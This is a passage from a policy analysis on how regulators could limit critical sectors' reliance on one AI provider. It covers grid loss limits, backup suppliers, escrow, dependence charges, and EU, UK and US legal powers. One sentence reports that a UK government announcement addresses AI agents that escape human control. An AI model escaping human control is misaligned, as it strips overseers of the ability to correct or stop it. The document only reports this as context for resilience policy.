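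Britain also requires engineers to plan each power station's connection so that no single fault cuts off more than 1,800 megawatts. This limit is in the *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026) of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid. Until 2014 the limit was 1,320 megawatts, which is now the figure for losses that the standard treats as normal rather than infrequent.

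The rule limits how much a single fault can remove, not the size of the company or the power station. A 3,000-megawatt station (an invented example) can comply if it connects through separate equipment, so that one fault removes only half its output. An AI provider could likewise serve most of a country's hospitals from separate data centres and with separate versions of its model, so that one technical fault would cut off only some hospitals. This separation would not help if the provider went bankrupt, because all its hospitals would lose the model.

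#### What the reserves leave out

Britain's electricity reserves cover the loss of any single generating unit but not every combination of simultaneous losses. Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved this policy again on 28 May in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). NESO, the grid operator, estimated that covering all single-unit losses costs £170 million. Covering simultaneous losses as well would double its spending on the main type of fast reserve, and suppliers don't yet have enough of it to sell.

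On 9 August 2019, a wind farm and a gas power station in Britain failed almost together after a lightning strike, cutting off power to more than a million customers. Grid rules have required a yearly report on the risk of such coinciding failures since 2020, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

NESO calculates that adding 200 megawatts of fast reserve would cut the expected frequency of falls below 49.2 hertz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23 years. Such figures are hard to defend. Ofgem rejected NESO's first version of the plan in December 2025, and Keith Bell, the professor who reviewed it, found the evidence reasonable but too unclear to give others confidence in the level of risk. NESO had long records of past faults to work from, while an AI regulator would start with much less data.

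#### The same test for AI

The equivalent rule for AI would require a sector to keep running without any one AI system. The regulator would check each system in turn. For every system s and critical function f,

a_fs × (1 − r_f) ≤ L_f

As in the formula for net dependence, a_fs is the share of the work that uses the system, and r_f is the share of that work that tested fallbacks restore in time. L_f is the largest share of the service that the public can do without for that long.

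Suppose a region's hospitals discharge 1,000 patients a day and can safely postpone 200 of those discharges. They use Alder, the invented model from earlier examples, for 600 discharges, and staff can handle 450 of those on paper. Losing Alder would stop the other 150, which is within the 200 that can be postponed, so the region passes. The hospitals use Birch for another 250 discharges, and staff can handle only 20 of those on paper. Losing Birch would stop 230, so the region fails. A 40 percent cap on gross dependence would have restricted Alder but not Birch.

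This test is nearly the same as a cap on net dependence, and supporters of a cap could fairly call it one. The main difference is that the regulator starts by deciding how much of the service must continue, and operators may then all use the same system if their fallbacks are good enough.

A sector can also share its reserves, as a power grid does. If four AI systems each do a quarter of the work and rarely fail together, emergency capacity for a quarter of the work covers the loss of any one of them. If one system does 70 percent of the work, the sector needs emergency capacity for 70 percent. The test would make heavy concentration expensive without forbidding it, though somebody would have to decide who pays for the reserves.

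### Keeping a second supplier in use

A backup supplier is much more useful if customers already send it some of their work. The EU applies this idea to clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a financial trade and protect each if the other defaults. European banks rely heavily on two London clearing houses, LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe, for contracts on euro interest rates. Both have been outside the EU since Brexit.

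The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2987* (2024), known as EMIR 3, doesn't limit how much business a bank may send to London. Instead, firms with large positions must hold an "active account" at a clearing house inside the Union. The legal text, which ESMA publishes in its rulebook, sets these conditions:

- The contracts, computer links and internal procedures must always be in place.
- The firm must be able to clear all its new trades through the account, and to move a large number of existing ones there at short notice.
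- The firm must stress-test these arrangements at least once a year.
- A firm with at least €6 billion of these contracts outstanding must also clear a representative sample of real trades there.

ESMA's final technical standards require firms to show that the account can handle three times its usual volume, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Demands Proof That Financial Firms Handle Real Trading*. A supervisor can fine a firm that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

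The law requires only a small sample of real trades. In each reference period, a firm must clear five trades of each of the most common kinds, and the law allows at most 15 kinds, so the minimum never exceeds 75 trades per period. A period can be as short as a month for the largest firms. These trades keep the account working and its staff in practice but move little business.

#### What the active accounts have achieved

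By February 2026 about 500 firms had reported that the rule applied to them, according to ESMA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Effectiveness of the Active Account Requirement* (2026). They hold more than 90 percent of the EU's positions in these contracts, and most opened their accounts without trouble. Some clearing houses in the EU expanded their services in response, which suggests that guaranteed demand can attract new suppliers.

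Business has moved only slightly. The London clearing houses' share of the collateral that EU members post fell from 58 percent at the end of 2024 to 51 percent a year later, mainly because members posted more in the EU, not because they posted less in London. London still clears more than 90 percent of some products. Only some of the new accounts are used for regular trading, and small clients typically can't afford to use several clearing houses.

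If the aim is a working alternative in an emergency, these shares matter less than whether the EU accounts could take over London's business all at once. ESMA gives no results from the yearly stress tests, so the rule's main benefit remains unproven. A fuller assessment, due in 2027, must also cover stronger measures, including quantitative thresholds, so the EU may still add something like a cap.

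#### An active account for AI

A similar rule could require each large hospital to keep a contract with a second AI provider, send it a few real cases of every common type each month, and show once a year that the provider could handle a full day's work. The monthly cases would reveal expired passwords, missing approvals and instructions that the second model misreads. Most of the cost would come from testing and staff time, because the hospital would send the second provider so few requests. Small hospitals could share a contract or be exempt.

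A rule requiring a backup product would have to require a different model developer, not just a different software company. Otherwise, hospitals could comply by buying two products that run on the same model. Drills would have to check this too. If a hospital's main product runs on Alder and the drill only switches off that product, the backup will seem to work even if it also runs on Alder. Both software companies would have to block their own access to Alder during the drill, because the hospital can't see which model each product uses.

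Regulators would also need to check that each second supplier has enough capacity to serve all its emergency customers at once, as they would when measuring net dependence.

### The American policy on multiple vendors

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" but does not order any agency to use more than one AI provider. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". An agency could comply by making it easier to buy from several companies, yet still run all its important work on one model.

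A stricter provision of the memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the danger that a provider might withdraw a model during a war. It doesn't protect anyone from the government, whose order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

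Another provision could reduce the number of suppliers. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A provider that firmly limits how customers use its models could lose its contracts this way, leaving agencies with fewer alternatives if another provider failed.

The Pentagon had begun to diversify before the memorandum. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* reported in May that the department's research chief, Emil Michael, said it had made agreements with eight AI developers and would "never again" depend on a single model. Since June the Pentagon has added two models to its portal for unclassified work, as Vincent reported, and moved most classified work off Claude.

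The memorandum is therefore hard to credit with much of this progress. Agencies don't have to publish their new purchasing procedures, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they met the October deadline. The agreements with eight developers are also only a start, since Michael said connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. A better measure of progress would be how many important tasks staff have already done with a second model.

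### Falling back on staff or simpler software

Staff and simple software can protect a service when every large AI model is unavailable or makes the same mistake. For example, a bank could keep the fixed rules it used before buying an AI fraud detector. The rules might catch less fraud, but they would run on the bank's own computers and not inherit mistakes from the data AI models share.

Using the weaker method briefly may be much better than stopping. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments a day at a bank, of which an AI system misses 50 and the old rules miss 300. Over three days, the old rules would let through 750 more fraudulent payments than the AI system. That is serious, but probably less harmful than freezing all the bank's payments for three days. But over six months the extra fraud would exceed 45,000 payments, so the bank would also need a replacement for the AI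 system.

Aviation already has rules that keep people in practice. Autopilots do much of the flying, but regulators still require airline pilots to train in flying by hand, often in simulators. Staff at a hospital that used an AI system for every discharge paper would need similar practice, because new employees might never have written one themselves.

Skills can decline quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in about 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI tool. A few months later, the doctors found growths in only about 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a drill that staff passed before they got used to the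 AI.

Regular practice would be more reliable than a yearly drill alone. If the hospitals that use Alder for 600 discharges a day did 5 percent of them on paper, and each took an extra 20 minutes, the practice would add ten hours of staff time a day. Regulators could require more practice where the danger is greater, so that a payments team would practise often and a team that sorts routine letters would practise rarely.

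### Slower updates and earlier notice

A provider can stagger an update by giving it to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike has done since its faulty update of 2024. Regulators could also require providers to update neighbouring hospitals on different days. A bad version would then be less likely to disable all the hospitals that could take one another's patients.

Staggered updates catch crashes more easily than rare mistakes. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 requests on average. If the first group of customers sends 10,000 requests, the mistake has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once. The group would have to send about 30,000 requests to raise that chance to 95 percent, and somebody would still have to notice the mistake.

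When an update closes a security hole, waiting also leaves the last customers to receive it exposed for longer. The rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, even though a hurried repair can be faulty. CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to help detect new attacks.

Advance notice helps when a provider retires a model for its own reasons. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That may be enough for an AI office assistant, but the Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude. Notice periods for critical functions should therefore depend on how long operators take to test a replacement. EU law already requires transition periods in banks' contracts, and these could serve as a template.

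Longer notice requires the provider to keep old models running on computers that it could use for new ones. The provider could charge the remaining users for this, which would also encourage them to leave. No notice period would have helped with the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5.

### Making it easier to move

Portability standards make it easier to move work between providers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a competitor. For AI, a standard could cover the format of requests, the records of past work, and how an agent connects to other software. The Pentagon is asking cloud companies to prioritize such connections, according to Rand Waldron, a vice president at Oracle, in the Defense One article. Oracle would benefit from this, since it sells cloud services to the government.

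A common format lets operators send the same request to a different model, but the new model may respond differently. Instructions that work well with Alder may work poorly with Birch. Operators should therefore keep a set of past cases with known correct answers, such as 500 old discharge papers, and test any possible replacement on them. A hospital could then find many of Birch's mistakes in an afternoon, before they affect patients.

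If every bank used the same program to switch between Alder and Birch, a fault in that program could cut all of them off from both models. A standard for such programs that several companies can implement separately would reduce this danger.

#### A copy for emergencies

An escrow rule would require a provider to deposit a copy of its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) with a trusted third party, which would release the copy if an agreed event occurred, such as the provider's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, requires companies that register domain names to deposit their customer records in escrow.

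A stored copy of an AI model can provide a service only if someone has suitable chips, the software that runs the model, and engineers who know how to operate it. Getting these after the provider fails could take months, so it would be useful to pay another company to keep some servers ready and run the copy in regular drills. This could be very expensive for the largest models.

Escrow also creates another place where thieves could steal the model, and there might be nobody to fix security flaws in the copy. It works best when the developer goes bankrupt, because a bankrupt developer no longer needs to keep the model to itself. It would be less dependable after a government order. For example, if the United States barred foreigners from using a model, an American escrow company presumably could not give the copy to a French hospital.

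### Charging for dependence

A charge, which Nagaraj and Lee recommend alongside a cap, would make operators pay for the danger they add to everyone else. Suppose n operators share a system that fails with probability p each day, one operator's failure does harm h, and harm rises with the square of the number that fail together. If one operator moved to an equally reliable, independent system, expected harm would fall by

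2(n − 1) × p × (1 − p) × h

In theory, this is the right charge for each operator. If p is 1 percent and h is £10,000, to take illustrative values, an operator that shares its system with nine others should pay about £1,780 a day, one that shares with a single other should pay about £200, and one that uses a system alone should pay nothing.

Regulators don't know p or h for most services. If they set the charge too low, operators will pay it and keep using the same AI system, so a charge gives less certainty than a cap about how much could fail at once. A charge would also take money from hospitals that may need it to test a fallback, although the regulator could return the revenue as grants for that purpose.

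Western Australia's electricity market avoids putting a price on harm by dividing the cost of reserves among generators according to how much reserve each one makes necessary. Suppose three AI providers do 60, 30 and 10 percent of a sector's work, and each percentage point of emergency capacity costs £1 million. All three split the cost of the first 10 points, the two largest split the next 20, and the largest pays for the last 30 alone. The largest pays about £43 million of the £60 million total, or 72 percent, and would presumably pass this on to its customers.

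#### The options for European finance

The most systemically important banks must already hold extra capital, in amounts that rise with the danger they pose. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisory committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) suggest that supervisors could also require more capital from a bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently. They don't propose linking the amount to how many other banks use the same provider, but a supervisor with good registers of banks' providers could do so.

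Extra capital would help a bank survive the losses from an AI failure, and the cost might persuade it to improve its fallbacks. It would not keep payments moving during an outage. The committee's report also has these proposals:

| Proposal | How it could help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted liquidity rules and central bank lending | Banks have cash if AI speeds up withdrawals | Does not restore an AI service |
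| Stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price moves | People get time to step in when many AI systems sell at once | Traders may rush to sell before the halt |
| Labels on financial products that use AI | Customers know when AI influences a decision | Few customers could judge shared dependence |
| "Skin in the game" for AI providers | Providers lose money when their systems cause harm | Needs clear legal responsibility |
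| A minimum "level of sophistication" for users | Only firms that understand the risks use AI | May exclude small firms |
| More staff and computing power for supervisors | Supervisors can spot shared risks sooner | Expensive, and experts are scarce |

Making providers share the losses could encourage them to test updates and keep spare servers, but it could not stop a government from withdrawing a model. Providers might also buy insurance, though Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the risk could then build up at a few insurers.

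Circuit breakers could be useful outside financial markets too. For example, a bank's payments agent could pause automatically when it releases twice as many payments as usual, and a grid operator could require approval when an agent changes too many repairs at once. Such limits wouldn't catch a slow stream of small mistakes, but they are cheap, and they work even if every operator's agent runs on the same model.

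Cecchetti and colleagues think that existing tools, if regulators adjust them, are probably sufficient to keep the financial system resilient, but that the concentration of AI providers and the uniformity of models may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". They also point out that the EU authorities responsible for financial stability have no power to regulate AI providers. The tools they list are therefore much more useful for preparing banks for failures than for reducing how many banks fail together.

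### Matching rules to failures

The table leaves out the largest-loss test and the charges because they protect a service only by giving operators a reason to adopt the other measures.

| Failure | Most useful measures | Less reliable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Second supplier in regular use, staff or simpler software | Portability, if nobody has tested the switch |
| Faulty update | Staggered updates | Second supplier, if it lacks spare capacity |
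| Security flaw | Staff or simpler software while the provider repairs it | Second supplier, whose model may have the same flaw |
| Planned retirement of a model | Notice, portability | Escrow, because the provider has not failed |
| Sudden government order | Staff or simpler software, second supplier in another country | Escrow, because the order may cover the copy |
| Provider's bankruptcy | Second supplier in regular use, escrow with servers ready | Staff alone, who may not cope for months |
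| Mistakes that several models share | Simpler software, staff who check the results | Second supplier, staggered updates |
| Agents that all make the same choice | Automatic pauses | Second supplier, whose agents may choose alike |

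## Who could set and enforce a limit across sectors?

An energy regulator can fine a grid operator and a health regulator can inspect a hospital, but neither usually knows how much the other's sector depends on the same AI system. Enforcing a limit across sectors would require an authority that can collect data from all of them and order an organization to change supplier. European, British and American laws each grant parts of this power, but they divide it among many bodies and mostly reserve the strongest parts for threats from hostile states.

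As of December 2026, the main EU, British and American laws on AI and critical infrastructure, and the most closely related pending bills, contain no numerical cap on dependence on an AI system. The closest proposal in these three places concerned companies that manage IT, and it did not include a number. Another country, or a single agency's purchasing rules, could still have a cap.

### A British proposal to limit customers

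On 5 February a committee of MPs debated an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have limited how many customers a managed service provider could serve in a sector (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, 2026). These providers run other organisations' help desks, networks or back-ups. Amendment 10 would have required each provider to stay below a "critical risk threshold", the number of customers at which an incident would probably disrupt the economy or daily life significantly. A provider already above the threshold would have had to reduce its customer numbers, ending contracts if necessary.

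A threshold based on harm makes sense, because losing three large hospitals can matter more than losing 20 small clinics. But the provider would have had to work out the number itself, without knowing how well its customers could manage without it. It could also have stayed below the threshold in each of health, water and energy, yet still disrupted part of all three at once. The rule would probably not have covered a company that only sells access to an AI model, because such a company does not manage its customers' IT.

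The opposition's spokesman had "many reservations" about the amendment. It could interfere with customers' choice, and it could keep small operators from using the scarce security experts they needed to comply with the rest of the bill. The second objection is strong and also applies to AI. A hospital that has to give up its supplier because too many others use it may not find a better one.

### European powers

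The EU's NIS2 directive sets cyber security rules for medium and large organisations in 18 critical sectors. They must manage the risks from their direct suppliers and report serious incidents, and national authorities can inspect them and order them to fix weaknesses. An authority could hardly use the directive to make a hospital leave a well-run AI provider, because being widely used is not a security weakness.

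NIS2 also lets national authorities, the European Commission and the EU's cyber security agency jointly assess a technology supply chain that many sectors share. When choosing which supply chain to assess, they should consider how far critical organisations rely on a product, whether they use it for critical functions, and whether alternatives exist. These are nearly the same factors that make up net dependence, so a joint assessment of AI models could produce the first count across sectors. Operators would have to take the results into account, but they would not have to meet a limit.

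The Critical Entities Resilience directive covers a wider range of dangers. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, which then have nine months to assess their risks, including their dependence on other sectors. The entities must also consider alternative supply chains when they plan how to recover. A foreign order that withdraws a model seems like the kind of event they should plan for, but each entity plans only for itself.

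The AI Act applies directly to model developers. If a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, its provider must assess and reduce them, secure the model, and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission can demand information, fine the provider, and restrict or withdraw the model. Withdrawing a popular model would cut off all its users at once, causing the kind of harm a cap is meant to limit. The power to demand information is more useful, but the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities as well as its reach, so a provider could argue that shared dependence alone doesn't count as systemic risk.

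A revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which the European Commission proposed in January 2026, could impose limits on users of technology. It would let the EU act against undue foreign interference and "critical dependencies" in technology supply chains, according to the Commission's *Cybersecurity package*. The Commission could designate countries that pose serious and structural risks, and suppliers linked to them, as Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* explains. It could then restrict the use of some equipment in essential sectors or make operators phase it out within a set period, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*.

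These risks include a foreign country's influence over a supplier, which could disrupt the supplier's service, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026). The American order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 is arguably an example. But to act on it, the Commission might have to name the United States as a country of concern, a drastic step if the aim is only to keep most hospitals from relying on the same model. A European provider could serve every hospital in the EU without triggering these powers.

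### Britain's critical suppliers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the UK's only cross-sector cyber rules, but it was not yet law at the start of December. The House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Under the bill, 12 sector regulators could designate critical suppliers, according to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* states that the company must directly supply an organisation that the regulator oversees, and that an incident in the company's systems must be able to cause significant disruption to the economy or daily life. The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically buy the service elsewhere. A designated supplier would have security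 duties, with inspections and fines, but no limit on its customers.

The direct-supply condition could exclude many AI developers. Suppose a hospital buys discharge software that runs on Alder, the invented model from earlier examples. The health regulator could designate the software company but not Alder's developer, Firm P, unless Firm P also sold directly to hospitals. If Firm P supplied a regulated cloud company, the Information Commission, which oversees digital services, might be able to designate Firm P. Whether anyone could supervise Firm P would therefore depend on how its customers bought the model.

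Regulators would have to coordinate their decisions. In the government's example of a company that supplies both water and energy operators, the two regulators consult each other and align their timing, then issue separate notices. This would spare the supplier some confusion, but the example doesn't make anyone responsible for adding up how much the two sectors depend on that supplier.

The bill's strongest powers over users concern national security. In August the government proposed letting ministers order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital services to stop buying a supplier's products, restrict their use or remove them, according to The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. Ministers want these powers mainly for suppliers with ties to hostile states. Ministers might also be able to use the powers against a dangerous shared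 dependence, but only by treating it as a national security threat.

In committee, a minister rejected special AI reporting duties because the bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). But by October the government was exploring ways, including reports of near misses, to strengthen the bill against AI risks to hospitals and utilities (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Better reports would help to measure dependence, but the announcement covers attacks and agents that escape human control, not too many operators choosing the same model.

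### American powers

Each critical sector in the United States has a lead federal agency, but many rely largely on voluntary cooperation. The electricity grid is an exception. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes binding standards for the high-voltage network, and a federal commission approves them. A company that violates one can be fined more than $1 million a day. One standard requires grid companies to assess the security of suppliers of important control software, but it doesn't limit how many companies may choose the same supplier.

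The federal commission can order a new standard on a particular subject, so it might be able to ask for a limit on AI dependence. Its authority covers companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid. It could therefore restrict a grid operator's use of Alder, but it could not give orders to Firm P or count the hospitals that use the same model.

#### Bank regulators in 2026

On 17 April the three main federal bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk and left out generative and agentic AI, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, wrote that the regulators had signalled that the technology was changing too fast for definitive guidance.

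The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in the autumn with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers vendors and how a bank would keep critical work going if an AI system failed. But the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to add up their AI risks. This approach is reasonable for judging whether a particular use is safe, but it could let a bank examine 20 uses of one model separately without learning what it would lose if all 20 stopped.

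*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks and that their umbrella group published its own questions for AI inspections in September. Even counting the banks that depend on one AI system would therefore require federal and state regulators to combine their data.

Examiners can already obtain some of the information. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The regulators could just as easily ask which American model each critical function uses and when the bank last tested a replacement.

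#### Congress and the Pentagon

In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) describes a pending Senate bill that would make companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million report on their security. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model. The bill would give one large customer, the Pentagon, more information about its suppliers but, as Vincent describes it, would not restrict how much the Pentagon relies on any of them.

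The defence law for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer. A dependence rule with a threshold based on user numbers would have the same flaw, because three engineers can use one model to plan the repairs for an entire grid.

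The table compares what these powers allow.

| Law or regulator | Data collection | Binding orders on AI providers | Limits on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | From operators, and through joint assessments | Only if the directive covers the provider | Security orders, but no maximum share |
| Critical Entities Resilience directive | From operators | Generally none | Resilience duties, but no maximum share |
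| AI Act | From providers | Yes, including withdrawal of a model | Only indirectly |
| Revised Cybersecurity Act (proposed) | Through joint assessments | Mainly through restrictions on their customers | Yes, for high-risk suppliers |
| British bill (pending) | From operators and designated suppliers | Security duties for designated suppliers | Yes, on national security grounds |
| American grid standards | From grid companies | None | Possible, but no standard sets a share |
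| American bank regulators | From banks and some of their suppliers | Limited | Orders to individual banks over unsafe practices |
| Senate defence bill (pending) | From large Pentagon suppliers | Reporting duties | None |

### A grid operator in breach

Suppose a country caps net dependence on any one provider at 30 percent of each critical function. The numbers here are invented. Eastern Grid uses Alder to plan repairs for 12 percent of the country's power lines, and two other operators use it for another 10 and 6 percent. None of the three has a tested fallback, so net dependence on Firm P is 28 percent.

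A fourth operator, with 8 percent of the lines and no fallback, then adopts Alder. The total rises to 36 percent, and Eastern Grid becomes part of a breach although it has changed nothing, so the rule has to specify who must act.

#### Who is bound, and who makes the cut

The rule could bind Firm P, which could have refused the fourth customer. But Firm P may not know that an operator reaches Alder through another company's software, and it can't judge whether the operator's fallback works. A rule that binds the operators would be easier to enforce, since they have licences and assets in the country, but no operator controls the total dependence on Alder. The law could therefore place the limit on operators and require providers to supply data.

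It also has to cover small companies that together pose a large risk. The British bill would regulate companies that control at least 300 megawatts of electricity demand, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Suppose ten companies, all below that threshold, each control 200 megawatts of car charging with agents that run on Alder. If a faulty update made all the agents start charging cars at once, demand would jump by 2,000 megawatts, more than the 1,800-megawatt loss that British engineers plan for.

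The four grid operators must cut their combined dependence by 6 percentage points to return to 30 percent. Suppose removing each point costs Eastern Grid £3 million and the other three operators £1 million, £2 million and £4 million.

| Who makes the cut | Eastern Grid | Second operator | Third operator | Newcomer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to use | 2 points | 1.7 points | 1 point | 1.3 points | £15 million |
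| Only the newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 points | £24 million |
| Only the operator with the lowest cost | 0 | 6 points | 0 | 0 | £6 million |

The cheapest method could also be fair if the other three paid the second operator for its work. The authority would have to check that the operator's costs were low for a good reason and not because its drills were too easy.

Registration in advance would prevent most of these disputes. If the newcomer had to apply before adopting Alder, the authority could tell it that only 2 points remained under the limit. The newcomer could then use Alder for a quarter of its lines, or use it for all of them and build a fallback that restores three quarters of the work. Registrations should expire after a few years so that early users don't keep their advantage forever.

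#### What to count

The main limit should apply to the provider, because the four operators could satisfy a limit on versions by splitting their use between Alder 3 and Alder 4.

A system's share should be its percentage of all the lines, not just of those whose repairs AI plans. Suppose Alder plans repairs for 36 percent of all lines and Birch for 24 percent. Alder then has 60 percent of the AI work. If Birch's users go back to planning by hand for 10 percent of all lines, Alder's share of the AI work rises to 72 percent, although losing Alder would do no more harm than before. A rule based on that share could therefore penalize operators because others had stopped using AI.

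The share also needs to be measured over a sensible area. A national share of 20 percent may look safe even if every operator in one region uses Alder and none can lend its neighbours a working repair plan.

#### Who computes the share

A central office could collect the same data from every sector's regulator, calculate the share of infrastructure that depends on each AI system, and tell each regulator how much room is left under the limit. The sector regulators would still enforce the limit, because an energy regulator, for example, is better placed to judge whether a grid operator can safely change its software.

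A cross-sector office would need some power of its own, because every sector could obey its limit and still rely on the same provider. The office could be allowed to lower the limit for that provider in each sector, for example from 30 percent to 20 percent. An energy regulator might object that its operators were being restricted because of hospitals' choices, so the law would have to specify whose decision prevailed.

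This office would also need enough staff. In November a House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen cyber security regulation and make sure regulators had enough resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

#### Consequences, deadlines and exceptions

Eastern Grid should not have to pay a fine just because another operator chose the same model. The first consequence of exceeding the limit could be a ban on new critical uses of Alder, followed by a plan for each operator to reduce its dependence. Fines would make sense for false reports, untested fallbacks and missed deadlines.

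The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, so a year might be a reasonable starting point for Eastern Grid's deadline. Eastern Grid could comply sooner by testing a fallback. To make its 2-point cut, it would need to show that its engineers could plan a sixth of its repairs without Alder. They could probably do this long before a second model had all its safety approvals.

Three exceptions seem necessary. Operators should be able to exceed the limit when another provider fails and they have to move quickly. They should get more time to comply if no approved alternative has spare capacity. They should also be able to use the only model that can deal with an urgent threat, such as an attack in progress. Each exception should have an end date, because one extension can easily follow another, as happened with the large Indian payment apps.

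### Providers and grids that cross borders

Limiting operators avoids some of the difficulty of regulating a foreign provider. A British regulator can tell a British grid operator to use less of an American model even if it has no power over the developer. The regulator still needs the developer's data to find indirect uses, and it can't stop the American government from withdrawing the model.

Some limits make little sense within one country. France has a single operator for its high-voltage grid, so a model's share of the national planning work could easily be zero or 100 percent. A 30 percent cap on gross dependence would force that operator to divide its work among at least four systems, or do much of it without AI. A cap on net dependence would let it use one model if it had a good fallback. Neighbouring countries could also count their operators together, since their grids are connected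 and a failure in one can affect the others.

Countries also need to share data about fallbacks, because operators in several of them may be counting on the same spare servers. The British government has proposed limiting international information-sharing under its bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That group includes the United States and most of Europe, but not Japan, South Korea or India. A provider could promise the same servers to operators in Britain and in those three countries without Britain learning of it.

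### When banning a supplier defeats the limit

Governments that worry about dependence also ban suppliers they distrust, which leaves operators with fewer alternatives. For example, the American defence law for 2026 bans products such as DeepSeek from Pentagon use. A ban, like a provider's closure, raises the remaining providers' shares. If three approved providers had 40, 35 and 25 percent of a market with a 40 percent cap, banning the smallest could raise the others to about 53 and 47 percent, so the government's security decision would put both over the cap.

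Under the proposed EU framework, authorities assessing a supplier would at least consider market supply, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. In Britain, MPs voted 255 to 77 in June against requiring the government to publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Ministers might have had to explain in such a strategy which suppliers could replace a banned one, though it would not have set any cap.

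Secrecy could make the conflict worse. Under the British proposal, ministers could bar a company from discussing an order and keep the supplier's name from the public. If a minister secretly told one grid operator to stop using Birch, other operators might keep naming Birch as their fallback, and their regulator might credit them for it. The office that calculated the shares would therefore have to see secret orders.

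It could also estimate the effect of a ban before ministers decided. If the danger was not immediate, ministers could phase the supplier out as other providers gained capacity. But they shouldn't keep a supplier that might sabotage the grid merely to hold down the other providers' shares, because it would be a poor backup.
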